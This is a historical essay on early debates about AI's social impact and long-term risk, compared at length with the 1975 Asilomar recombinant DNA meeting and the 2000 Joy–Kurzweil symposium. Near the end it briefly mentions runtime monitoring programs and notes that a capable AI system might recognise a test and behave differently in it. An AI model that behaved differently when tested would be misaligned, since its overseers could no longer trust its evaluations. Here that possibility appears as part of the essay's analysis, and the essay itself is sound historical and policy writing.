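Kling's reference list suggests where his interests lay. It includes Weizenbaum's article, a study of the political economy of health care, a study of what cities really gain from their information systems, and his own memo, "Urban Data Systems and Shifts of Power". Michie had also written about computers that run a city, but he worried that nobody would understand them. Kling's title raises a different possibility, that a data system could work as intended and give some people in the city power over others. This is closer to two of the dangers on Cordell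 Green's list from Villa Serbelloni, the megalomaniac and the coercive democracy.

The burst of attention seems to have had little effect on later research. In 2016 the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing papers, listed one citation of the Delphi study. Such databases miss many older references, so the actual count is surely higher.

### Two panels in May 1978

Five years later, AI researchers near San Francisco held two panel discussions in front of an audience, at Stanford on 11 May 1978 and at Berkeley later that month. Freksa's *The Future of AI and its Impact on Society* reports on both. His account is not neutral, because he attended the Berkeley discussion and what he heard there plainly annoyed him.

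The Stanford panellists all agreed that AI was still an infant field. John McCarthy pointed out that it had taken 90 years to get from Mendel's laws of heredity to Watson and Crick's discoveries about genes, even though some clever people had been working on the problem. Edward Feigenbaum, who advised on defence projects, speculated that by 1990 AI would produce a "defense biggie", such as an information retrieval system, that would bring in enough money for researchers to coast for a long time.

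Someone in the audience asked whether people wanted such a system if it might interfere with their privacy. Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University replied that encryption would improve faster than codebreaking. His answer missed much of the problem, because a government can do a lot of harm by searching records it can already read. McCarthy added that the country had a real defence problem that researchers should help solve, and nobody contradicted him.

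The Berkeley panel was supposed to be about AI's impact on society. Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic, moderated it. The seven panellists included the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI. He spent about twenty minutes on whether people are programmed, until a computer enthusiast in the audience stopped him by asking about home computers.

The others did discuss society, but mostly in terms of products. Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute admitted that people might misuse AI. His example was that advertisers might one day send him unwanted advertisements through the electronic message system, though he thought a program could filter them out. Milton Waxman of Hughes Aircraft raised the possibility that "Big Brother" could use machines that understand speech to monitor conversations. He also said that so much computer vision research was military because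 the military was most interested in it and paid for it.

The audience pressed the issues harder than the panel did. One person compared AI research to atomic research and asked how the panellists felt about what they were doing. Nilsson answered that his work was important for society and that he could imagine circumstances in which he would work on "some defense item". Another audience member asked why the panel had computer experts but no experts on society. William Olson had made the same complaint six years earlier about the Villa Serbelloni panel, and Daniel Bobrow sat on both panels. At Berkeley, Bobrow closed by admitting that AI had potential dangers and that AI workers had to decide how to use intelligence appropriately.

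Freksa concluded that the speakers had thought mainly about the effects they intended and very little about side effects. They sometimes seemed to assume that "society" would decide what it wanted and have the expertise to decide well. He objected that most people are not experts, and so can usually judge a new technology only after it has arrived. The public might not find out about a human-level machine until somebody had built it, so this is a good reply to McCarthy's 1972 argument that policy could wait until researchers understood more.

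### Trappl's meeting in Austria

Robert Trappl, who worked on AI and medical cybernetics at the University of Vienna, wanted something more systematic than occasional conference discussions, so he persuaded the Austrian science ministry to pay for a study. He then organised a three-day meeting in August 1983 with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute near Vienna with members from both the Soviet bloc and the West.

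The field was now attracting large sums of money, unlike in Britain at the time of the Lighthill review. In *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, the book from the meeting, Trappl (1986) cited Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, large programmes in Britain and the European Community, and more than $100 million of venture capital for AI software companies in the United States. He had become troubled by the possible effects of his own research. He wrote that AI researchers were seeing more and more colleagues go to work for defence agencies, and that some wondered whether their own position was uncomfortably close to that of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

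Trappl defined the goal as determining and assessing the impacts of AI, to avoid damage and encourage useful work. He invited twelve researchers and asked each for a position paper predicting the main areas of research over the next ten years and the effects on science and technology, society and the economy. He also invited them to speculate about long-range results and to say which research they would support. None of the questions was directly about loss of control, though the researchers could have discussed it under long-range results.

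*Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983) collected the papers that participants could read before they met. The book contained revised versions, with some changes to the list of authors.

| Author | Country | Subject, from the title | 1983 papers | 1986 book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Arbib | United States | Being human in the computer age | No | Yes |
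| Margaret Boden | Britain | Impacts of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Stefano Cerri | Italy | AI and education | Yes | Yes |
| Ivan Havel | Czechoslovakia | AI and human self-understanding | Yes | Yes |
| Friedhart Klix | East Germany | Aspects of AI research | Yes | No |
| Makoto Nagao | Japan | Social and economic impacts | Yes | Yes |
| Nils Nilsson | United States | Employment and income | Yes | Yes |
| Roger Schank and Stephen Slade | United States | Social and economic impacts | Yes | Yes |
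| Tibor Vámos | Hungary | Subjective views on AI's future | Yes | Yes |

Trappl had also invited Dmitry Pospelov from the Soviet Union, but neither collection has a paper by him. Klix is not in the book either, which left it with two authors from the Soviet bloc.

The contributors did not sign a joint conclusion, so the book is not an expert panel's report in the usual sense. Trappl wrote an overview, but he described it as his own "somewhat biased" view and not a summary of the meeting. Without a joint conclusion, nobody had to soften a paper to suit a cautious colleague, but a minister who wanted to know what AI researchers recommended had to read eight papers and decide which to believe.

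The authors may have had trouble agreeing anyway. Trappl mentions a survey at that summer's main AI conference that found 143 different definitions of artificial intelligence.

He invited only AI researchers, accepting that this risked overspecialisation and omissions, because he thought people with a shared background could have more involved discussions. Sociologists, political scientists and decision makers were to join a second conference based on the book. Michie had planned his own second conference in much the same way.

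### What Boden expected

Boden's paper covered many areas of research, including computer vision, robotics, language and education, and AI's effects on psychology, society and the economy. Some of her most specific warnings were about expert systems, which are programs that store a specialist's knowledge, often as rules, and use it to give advice. With MYCIN, a famous example, a doctor answered questions about a patient's infection and received recommendations for antibiotics and doses. Trappl thought researchers had probably built more than a thousand such systems, in fields from geology to law.

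The simplest kind of expert system reasons by applying one rule after another. For example, one rule might be that a patient with a certain test result probably has a certain infection, and another that patients with that infection should get a certain drug. If a nurse asks why the program recommends the drug, it can list the two rules. Boden pointed out that the programs of the time could not do much more than this. They could not check whether the conclusion made sense given the rest of medicine, or adjust the explanation to what the nurse already knew. As programmers added rules independently of each other, the interactions between rules became too difficult to control, so the system became less reliable and harder to understand.

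She expected such programs to reduce the power of doctors, lawyers and teachers, which she thought would certainly have advantages. A nurse with a good program might do some of a specialist's work. But she thought it dangerous to replace professional advice with programs that were inadequate or poorly understood. Some programs had taken several years to write, and their original programmers might have retired or died, leaving no one who fully understood them, even among computer scientists. She recommended documenting clearly what each program did and how.

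This danger resembled that of Michie's city network but was more immediate, since it needed only one program and a hospital that relied on it.

Boden also thought automation might free men to take jobs in nursing, education and social work, and to spend more time with their families, which could change ideas about masculinity. But people who worked and shopped from home terminals might become lonely, so she suggested community computer centres where they could meet. She thought writers who expected people to use AI systems as substitutes for human company grossly underestimated the difficulty of building such "friends-off-the-shelf", though she accepted that human relationships might suffer to some degree.

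She also worried that the public would take AI as proof that people are "mere machines" without free choice or moral responsibility, a conclusion she considered mistaken and socially harmful. In psychology, she argued, AI had instead made talk of the mind respectable again after behaviourists had treated it as unscientific, because AI researchers explained what a program does by how it represents the world.

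### Work and income

At Berkeley in 1978, Nilsson said it was unclear whether computers would create more jobs than they eliminated, as earlier industrial revolutions had done. Boden was also unsure in 1983. She expected AI to devastate traditional manufacturing and clerical work, but also expected new jobs in computing, leisure and the caring professions. She doubted that history was a safe guide to whether there would be enough new jobs, because AI could potentially apply to every job that did not depend on personal human contact. A weaver displaced by a machine that only weaves cloth can become a clerk, but AI might do clerical work too.

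Nilsson wrote about this in his paper for Trappl, and a version called "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income" came out in 1984. He argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human labour and that people should welcome this, since most of them would rather do something else with their time. But most people also depend on a job for their income.

Suppose an office replaces ten clerks, each paid $20,000 a year, with a machine that does the same work for $50,000 a year. Society as a whole is no poorer, but ten households have lost their wages. The $150,000 saved each year may go to the owners as profit or to customers through lower prices, but the clerks get none of it unless someone arranges for them to.

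Boden similarly concluded that people would have to find new ways to share work and distribute income, with income "not necessarily being closely linked to jobs". She expected the structure of society to change radically and warned that the transition would not be easy. Neither she nor Nilsson was an economist. The people who might have told them how a government could manage such a transition were invited to Trappl's second conference.

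## What did biologists do at Asilomar in 1975, and does the comparison hold?

The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on rules for their own experiments, and laboratories followed them. The AI researchers who met at Villa Serbelloni had not tried to set rules for their field. The biologists had already stopped the work that worried them most, and one government agency paid for most research in their field and could refuse to fund anyone who ignored the rules. AI had neither advantage in 2009, when the chairs of the AAAI panel compared their meeting with Asilomar, and still has neither in 2026.

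### The experiments that caused alarm

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts DNA with a restriction enzyme, a protein that bacteria use to destroy foreign DNA. One such enzyme leaves "sticky ends", so a piece of frog DNA, for example, will join with a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that bacteria carry outside their main genome. The researcher puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the frog DNA along with its own whenever it divides. Biologists call this cloning, and they call the plasmid, or a virus used the same way, a vector.

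The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which grows quickly and also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a culture dish cancerous. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that Berg suggested his graduate student Janet Mertz find out whether *E. coli* would take up SV40's genes. If it did, bacteria that got into a laboratory worker might pass tumour genes to the bacteria already in the worker's gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and others objected, and Berg called off the experiment in early 1972.

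The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives a different account, in which Berg never intended to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. But *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first meeting on the hazards to Mertz's plan, which fits Peterson's version better. Berg organised that meeting in January 1973, also at Asilomar, for about 100 scientists.

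Part of the problem was a lack of safety training. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist at Rockefeller University, recalled that most people entering the field were biochemists or molecular biologists, who had never learned the usual precautions against infecting themselves. Andrew Lewis, a government scientist who had made hybrids of SV40 and a human virus, worried about this when colleagues asked him for samples. Scientists were expected to share their materials, but he wanted to send the hybrids only to people who understood the risks and had suitable laboratories.

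By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and John Morrow had used plasmids to copy frog DNA in *E. coli*. When Boyer described his methods at a conference that June, someone remarked that biologists could now put together any DNA they wanted. The organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the dangers. Many participants had already left, but the rest agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a study group.

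### The 1974 letter

The group's answer was a letter in *Science* in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), eleven scientists asked colleagues throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

- Type 1 gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance genes that did not exist in nature.
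- Type 2 joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories were less strict about joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. Many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses, so they asked colleagues only to weigh such plans carefully. Peterson reports that the study group had disagreed about these experiments because some looked much more dangerous than others.

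The signatories also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting to be held early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

This was a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research. The National Library of Medicine calls it the first in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. The nearest earlier case Peterson found was in April 1940, when physicists agreed to stop publishing nuclear results that might help Germany and its allies build a bomb. Unlike the biologists, those physicists kept doing their experiments.

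Others reinforced the halt. One supplier shipped restriction enzymes with a printed notice forbidding customers to use them for the experiments in the letter. In Britain, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the same experiments. The public there was still nervous after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in March 1973 and two people died.

The letter was also specific enough for a biologist to tell whether a planned experiment was one of the two types to postpone. McCarthy's 1972 warning about self-improving systems gave AI researchers no similar way to tell which programs to stop writing.

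### Four days in February

Peterson counts 153 people at Asilomar: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Alex Capron, who was there, remembers scientists queuing for the payphone between sessions. He says in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that most were calling colleagues at home about exciting new results, even though the meeting was about danger.

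Some participants did not want to call any experiment hazardous, in case the halt became permanent. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Lewis, who had the hybrid viruses, wrote a minority report asking for more data before any recombinant DNA work went ahead. James Watson, a discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter seven months earlier. But according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), he now thought there was no danger and heckled that nobody could even measure the risks.

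Berg later recalled that the deadlock broke when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and requiring stricter precautions for riskier ones. People who could not agree on whether recombinant DNA was dangerous could then discuss which precautions a particular experiment needed, such as gloves or an airlock. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, suggested breeding bacteria and vectors that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous.

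A law professor, Roger Dworkin, then explained that scientists could be liable for harm their experiments caused, and that the Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces. This made voluntary rules look more attractive.

The organisers were wary of holding votes they might lose, but Brenner called for them anyway. The participants decided, though not unanimously, to resume most of the work under safeguards and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, each adding precautions to the one before.

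| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and probably slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Makes a new kind of organism, but probably not a more harmful one | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Could make an organism that causes disease or disrupts the environment | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria and vectors |
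| High | Could make an organism that does severe harm | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorous tests of the weakened bacteria and vectors |

Suppose a researcher wants to clone pieces of monkey DNA in *E. coli*, without yet knowing what the pieces contain. She would work out the precautions like this:

1. She looks up the source of the DNA. Monkeys are warm-blooded animals, and primates in particular, so their DNA is more likely than a frog's to hide a virus that can make people ill.
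2. This puts the experiment at the moderate level, so she needs a laboratory with low air pressure, safety cabinets, and the other precautions in the table.
3. She cannot use just any laboratory bacterium. She needs a bacterium and a vector that demonstrably grow poorly outside the laboratory.
4. Once she knows exactly what a piece of DNA contains, the requirements loosen. She may use existing vectors, and may move the work to a low-risk laboratory when safer vectors become available.

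A biologist working with frog DNA could have started in a low-risk laboratory, using the safest bacterium and vector available. She would have had to wait if the DNA contained a toxin gene, or if she wanted to grow more than ten litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product. She would handle the DNA in much the same way in each case, but she could work out the right level of containment before she started from what the DNA was and how much she would grow.

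The levels were partly guesswork. Berg and colleagues wrote that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and that people should raise or lower the classifications as they learned more. They also asked for experiments on how long lab bacteria survive outside the lab, which biologists knew very little about.

### From statement to guidelines

An NIH committee had to turn four pages into working rules. Its summer 1975 draft was weaker than many people expected. Berg objected, 48 biologists signed a letter of protest, and the committee tightened the draft in December. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, issued the guidelines in mid-1976.

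The biologists rated containment on two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and protective clothing. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3, named after the K-12 strain of *E. coli*. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut. EK2 required bacteria altered so that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to check the bacteria's safety by feeding them to animals.

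A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so even at a survival rate of one in 100 million, about ten bacteria from an EK2 strain would survive a one-millilitre spill. About 100,000 would survive a ten-litre spill, which helps explain why the biologists worried about volume.

The rules soon became looser. Scientists reviewed the evidence at workshops in 1977 and 1978 and generally concluded that the worst fears, such as new super-pathogens, would not come true. Revising the guidelines was still a struggle, which Fredrickson recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* as ending in December 1978. A further revision in January 1980 lowered physical containment for some experiments with K-12, a strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

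Peterson reports that no material escaped from laboratories after work resumed. This is weaker evidence for the guidelines than it seems, because most of the organisms were apparently harmless and laxer rules probably wouldn't have led to disaster either. The biologists showed that scientists can stop work, agree on precautions and relax them as evidence comes in, but they didn't have to show that their precautions could contain something really dangerous.

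### Why laboratories obeyed

NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, and government lawyers warned it that it lacked the authority to make "rules" in the legal sense. But few biologists could carry on for long without a grant. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its money from a laboratory that ignored the guidelines.

Companies did not depend on NIH grants, but Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that they complied with the guidelines voluntarily. They had a commercial reason to do so, because the government told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if the makers had followed the guidelines. Britain's Health and Safety Commission, by contrast, could legally enforce similar rules in both universities and companies.

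It also helped that few people could do the work. In 1975 only a handful of laboratories in the world could, according to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025). The people at Asilomar could therefore speak for much of the field, and anyone who broke the rules would probably have had to hide it from close colleagues.

Many of the scientists feared that outsiders would impose something worse. Capron remembers the lawyers warning that less well-informed people would step in if the scientists did not take the lead. Members of Congress introduced several bills, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance after public hearings in 1977, and other cities adopted their own, so the National Library of Medicine is wrong to say that no state or local controls became law.

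Finally, the moratorium gave people who disliked rules a reason to want them quickly, because the postponed experiments could not start until the guidelines came out. A colleague told Fredrickson that scientists were "close to mutiny" over the wait. Without the moratorium, anyone who opposed the guidelines could have kept working while the committee argued.

### Criticisms of the precedent

Luis Campos, a historian who helped organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, told its audience that people remember the 1975 meeting in three incompatible ways. Some see it as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless disruption of good science (roughly Watson's view), and others as an elite's attempt to protect itself from outside control.

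Evidence supports the last group's view. Berg drew up the guest list with recommendations from the other organisers and the chairs of the working groups. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People, but he could not come. He suggested a junior colleague from the same group, but they refused because they wanted senior scientists. David Baltimore opened the meeting by reminding everyone that they were there to discuss laboratory hazards, not whether anyone should do the research or how to prevent biological warfare.

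Susan Wright, a historian of the controversy, thinks the organisers deliberately excluded military, industrial and medical uses. In an email published in *spineless again*, a post by Biosafety Now, a campaign group she belongs to, she argues that the conference served to support an earlier decision to let NIH develop voluntary controls, and that this required leaving those uses out. Weapons may have been excluded simply because an international treaty banning biological weapons was about to take effect. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb says that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Discussing weapons at the conference would hardly have stopped them, but it might have made the other participants less confident that containing accidents was enough.

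Money was a more awkward omission. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb argues that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. Cobb is probably right, even though Berg seems to have had no part in the patent.

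The public heard about the decisions afterwards. The organisers admitted journalists on condition that they stayed for the whole conference and filed no stories until it ended. Fredrickson later brought in more outsiders, against the wishes of some scientists, because he believed NIH had to consult the public before it issued guidelines. His advisers included two college students, two ethicists and a judge. By the end of 1978 the NIH committee had six new members who were not biologists.

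Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this kind of self-regulation may win scientists acquiescence and freedom in the short run but eventually creates distrust.

Imperiale and Casadevall defend the meeting as "a remarkable success story". They point to the insulin, vaccines and crops that followed, and to guidelines that NIH kept revising, loosening some parts and strengthening others. This is a better reply to people who thought the research was too dangerous to continue than to Hurlbut, because someone can value insulin and still think that people other than molecular biologists should have had a say. Imperiale told Michigan Public that leaving the job to experts was entirely appropriate in 1975, when so few people did the work, but that researchers should no longer decide such things alone.

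Peterson's defence is narrower. He argues that experts in a new field have to pool what they know before anyone can estimate the risks, and that a temporary halt may give them time. But deciding whether society wants the technology is a different task, and many participants accepted that Asilomar was a poor way to do it. The distinction is fair, but the first task tends to affect the second, because it is much harder to ask whether laboratories should have started once they have paid for safety cabinets and resumed work.

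Events around Boston suggest that the scientists had less to fear from outsiders than they thought. Scheffler (2025) found in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules on recombinant DNA did not hinder research there and helped the commercial biotechnology industry operate. The area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

The 2025 meeting was partly meant to correct the faults of the 1975 one. About 300 people came from six continents, including artists, Indigenous people, activists and 60 younger researchers. They discussed weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and who should control all this. They could not agree on a joint statement, or even one for each theme, so they published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of the attendees. In 1975, participants had one question they could settle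 by voting, partly because the organisers had excluded the harder ones.

### What the AI panel borrowed

*Asilomar* has come to stand for scientists accepting responsibility as well as for laboratory rules. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats that acceptance as an act they performed in public. AI researchers could copy this act without a moratorium or a funder, and it was mostly what they took from Asilomar.

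In AAAI's interim report, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel they chaired shared the 1975 meeting's broad aim of social responsibility for scientists. They also wanted a report as crisp and digestible as the biologists' statement, for both scientists and the public. But they added that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists met during a moratorium and urgently needed to deal with a sudden new ability. AI was under no moratorium and had made what the chairs called "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace many AI researchers found somewhat disappointing.

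This was a reasonable description of AI in 2009. But the chairs also mentioned that people were deploying AI faster and relying on it more, and that software toolkits were giving developers outside the research community access to sophisticated methods. Those trends made the biologists' methods less obviously necessary and also harder to copy, because a small group of researchers can hold back a technique only while few other people have it.

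About five years later, Selman gave two further differences in his slides. The biologists' experiments carried immediate risks to the researchers and the population, which physical containment largely addressed. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed, or autonomous control, which self-driving cars need. He preferred to add safeguards to the systems themselves, such as constraints that researchers could prove a system would obey, or a separate program that monitored it as it ran.

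### The comparison in 2026

Of the chairs' three differences, slow progress was the first to stop applying. In the same slides, Selman reported that progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically and that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about the urgency. Few researchers in 2026 would call their field disappointingly slow. AI has also now had a sudden advance that demands attention, so that difference no longer holds either.

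AI still differs from 1970s biology in that it has no moratorium. In 1974, biologists everywhere put off the same experiments. An AI company can stop some of its own work, but its competitors may carry on, and the field has no agreed list of things that everyone has stopped doing. The chairs treated the moratorium as part of the background to the 1975 meeting, but it was also one of the main reasons the meeting succeeded, because it gave people who wanted to get back to work a reason to settle the rules quickly. An AI developer who has not stopped loses little from a long argument about rules.

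Most of the other conditions are now even less like those of 1975. Companies fund the largest AI systems with revenue and investors' money, so no public agency can stop the work by refusing a grant. To stop it, a government would need a law or control over something else the companies need, such as advanced chips.

The comparison is more mixed for the number of developers. Only a few organisations can afford to train the most capable systems, which resembles the situation in 1975. But when one of them publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can copy and change the model. The tools of biology are now cheap and widespread too, and Imperiale finds it hard to imagine a meeting like Asilomar happening again.

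Dangerous AI work is also harder to identify in advance. The researcher with the monkey DNA could look up her precautions on a short list before she began her experiment. An AI developer knows how much computing power a training run will use, but may learn what the system can do only by testing it afterwards. The same ability can also be useful or harmful depending on who has it. A program that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them.

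Containment transfers least well to AI. The biologists aimed to keep organisms inside the laboratory, whereas a company builds an AI system for people outside to use. Wiener's bottle factory causes harm while doing its ordinary job, so physical containment would not have saved its owner from bankruptcy. Berg and colleagues warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might bring serious problems, but left those for later, and biologists now face them. John Marken, a researcher at Caltech, told Michigan Public about plans for bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks, contrary to the 1975 assumption that engineered organisms would stay indoors.

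Selman's watching program is closer to Brenner's idea than to an airlock, since both build the safeguard into the thing that might escape. Brenner's version had the advantage that researchers could grow a weakened strain, expose it to outside conditions and count the survivors to see whether it met the standard of one in 100 million. An AI developer can count how often a system misbehaves in tests, but a system that behaves well in 100 million tests may still fail in a situation nobody thought to include. Unlike a bacterium, a capable enough system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

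Cobb concludes from the biologists' experience that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality. He thinks it is already too late to do much about AI until the harm becomes overwhelming. This is probably too pessimistic, because governments have imposed safety rules on cars and medicines long after companies began selling them. But he is right that agreement was easier when nobody had yet built a business on recombinant DNA. AI researchers were in a somewhat better position in 2009 than they are now, with less money at stake and fewer companies to persuade, but most of those at Asilomar that February saw no need to hurry.

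## What did the meetings of 2000 to 2008 add?

Between 2000 and 2008, people mostly outside academic AI brought long-term risk back into public discussion. They added numerical guesses about the chance of human extinction and a proposal to give up some lines of research, which the group at Villa Serbelloni had largely refused to consider. They convinced few AI researchers, partly because the best-known account of the long term came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts were easy to doubt.

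### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, designed processors and operating systems and had never worked on AI. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil after a conference, and Kurzweil gave him part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which people gain near immortality by merging with robots. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, explained why the book alarmed him.

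Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski imagined people leaving more and more decisions to machines because the machines' decisions had better results. Eventually the decisions would become too complex for people to make, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Michie had written something very similar about a city's computers in 1973. If people did keep control, Kaczynski expected it to belong to a small elite that no longer needed anyone else's labour.

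Joy's own argument was that a technology that can copy itself poses a danger that a bomb, which explodes only once, does not. Something that doubles every hour can become more than 16 million in a day. He saw this danger in genetic engineering, in robotics, and in nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought that knowledge alone would soon let a small group cause mass destruction. AI was only part of his worry, and his most vivid examples were an engineered plague and "gray goo", tiny machines that multiply until they destroy the biosphere.

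For robots, he relied on a forecast that computers in 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which requires about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. He thought this would be enough for the machines Kurzweil described, but did not explain how anyone would write the software. He had spent twenty years trying to make ordinary programs reliable, and admitted that they were "not nearly there yet". From this he concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things, so a plan to replace human bodies with robots would probably go wrong too. This argument is better than the one from computing power because it does not depend on predicting a date.

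He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected defensive shields because a shield powerful enough to destroy self-copying machines might attack the biosphere. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments.

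Biological weapons were a weaker model than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the 1972 convention, and the United States had given up the weapons but still studied biology. Joy wanted to limit knowledge that companies expected to profit from, and he acknowledged that it would be hard to tell legitimate work from forbidden work. He also did not say which robotics projects should stop, whereas the biologists' 1974 letter had named the experiments to postpone.

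Joy complained that many people who knew about the dangers "still seem strangely silent". When he pressed them, they told him that the worry was nothing new and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied it. His friend Danny Hillis, who had helped build a parallel supercomputer, said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

### The Stanford symposium

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy and Kurzweil together at Stanford on the afternoon of 1 April 2000 to discuss the question "Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?" In the announcement, which the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded as *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, the organisers argued that recent books by Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were "not the works of crackpots", even though their scenarios read like science fiction. Moravec, the founder of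 the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to outcompete people much as northern mammals had displaced South America's marsupials. About 700 to 800 people attended, according to an eyewitness account, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000).

Five others spoke. John Holland and John Koza had each invented ways of improving computer programs by variation and selection, as in biological evolution. Ralph Merkle worked on nanotechnology, and Kevin Kelly was an editor at *Wired*. Frank Drake, an astronomer, talked mainly about a search for extraterrestrial intelligence that he had led.

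Kurzweil argued that computing power had grown exponentially since mechanical calculators, long before the transistor, and would continue to do so. He said engineers could then scan a human brain and reproduce its workings in silicon. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, written by an attendee, Holland replied that software had not improved nearly that fast. He believed that intelligent machines would come eventually, but not by 2100, and said that predictions thirty years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them.

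Holland used the board game Go to explain why faster computers were not enough. Each of the 361 points on a standard board is empty, black or white. One more row and column would add 39 points and multiply the possible arrangements by 3³⁹, or about four billion billion. If computers doubled in speed every eighteen months, a program that examined every arrangement would need more than ninety years of progress to make up for the larger board. Koza agreed that matching a human mind would take far more computing power, although his programs had already reinvented some patented circuits.

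Moravec gave a more detailed timetable than Kurzweil. In Organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, a transcript of his talk, he estimated that a computer running a billion instructions per second was about equal to a guppy. He expected a robot vacuum cleaner before 2010, then four generations of general-purpose robots over thirty or forty years. The first would be comparable to a lizard, and the second, which could learn from reward and punishment, to a mouse. The third would rehearse its actions in a simulation of the world, and the fourth would add abstract reasoning.

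The speakers also disagreed about danger. Merkle wanted more research on whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders before anyone gave it up. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured, and Merkle said he was not sure. Another member of the audience wrote on Slashdot that Joy then asked for a show of hands. About half the hall thought nanotechnology favoured attack and about a third defence. But when Merkle asked who wanted more study, over two thirds raised their hands.

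Moravec made the most damaging objection to relinquishment, and he took it from Joy. He said that if these technologies needed no special materials and people could develop them on a small scale, the possibility of stopping them was "essentially zero". Companies would also keep developing them, because even a tiny improvement let one company grow at another's expense. He expected society to respond to attacks as an immune system does, with a thousand times as many people working on the defence as had created the threat. This might work against a terrorist's virus if enough people survived the first outbreak. It is much less reassuring as a defence against machines that can outthink all the defenders, and Moravec expected robots to succeed humanity.

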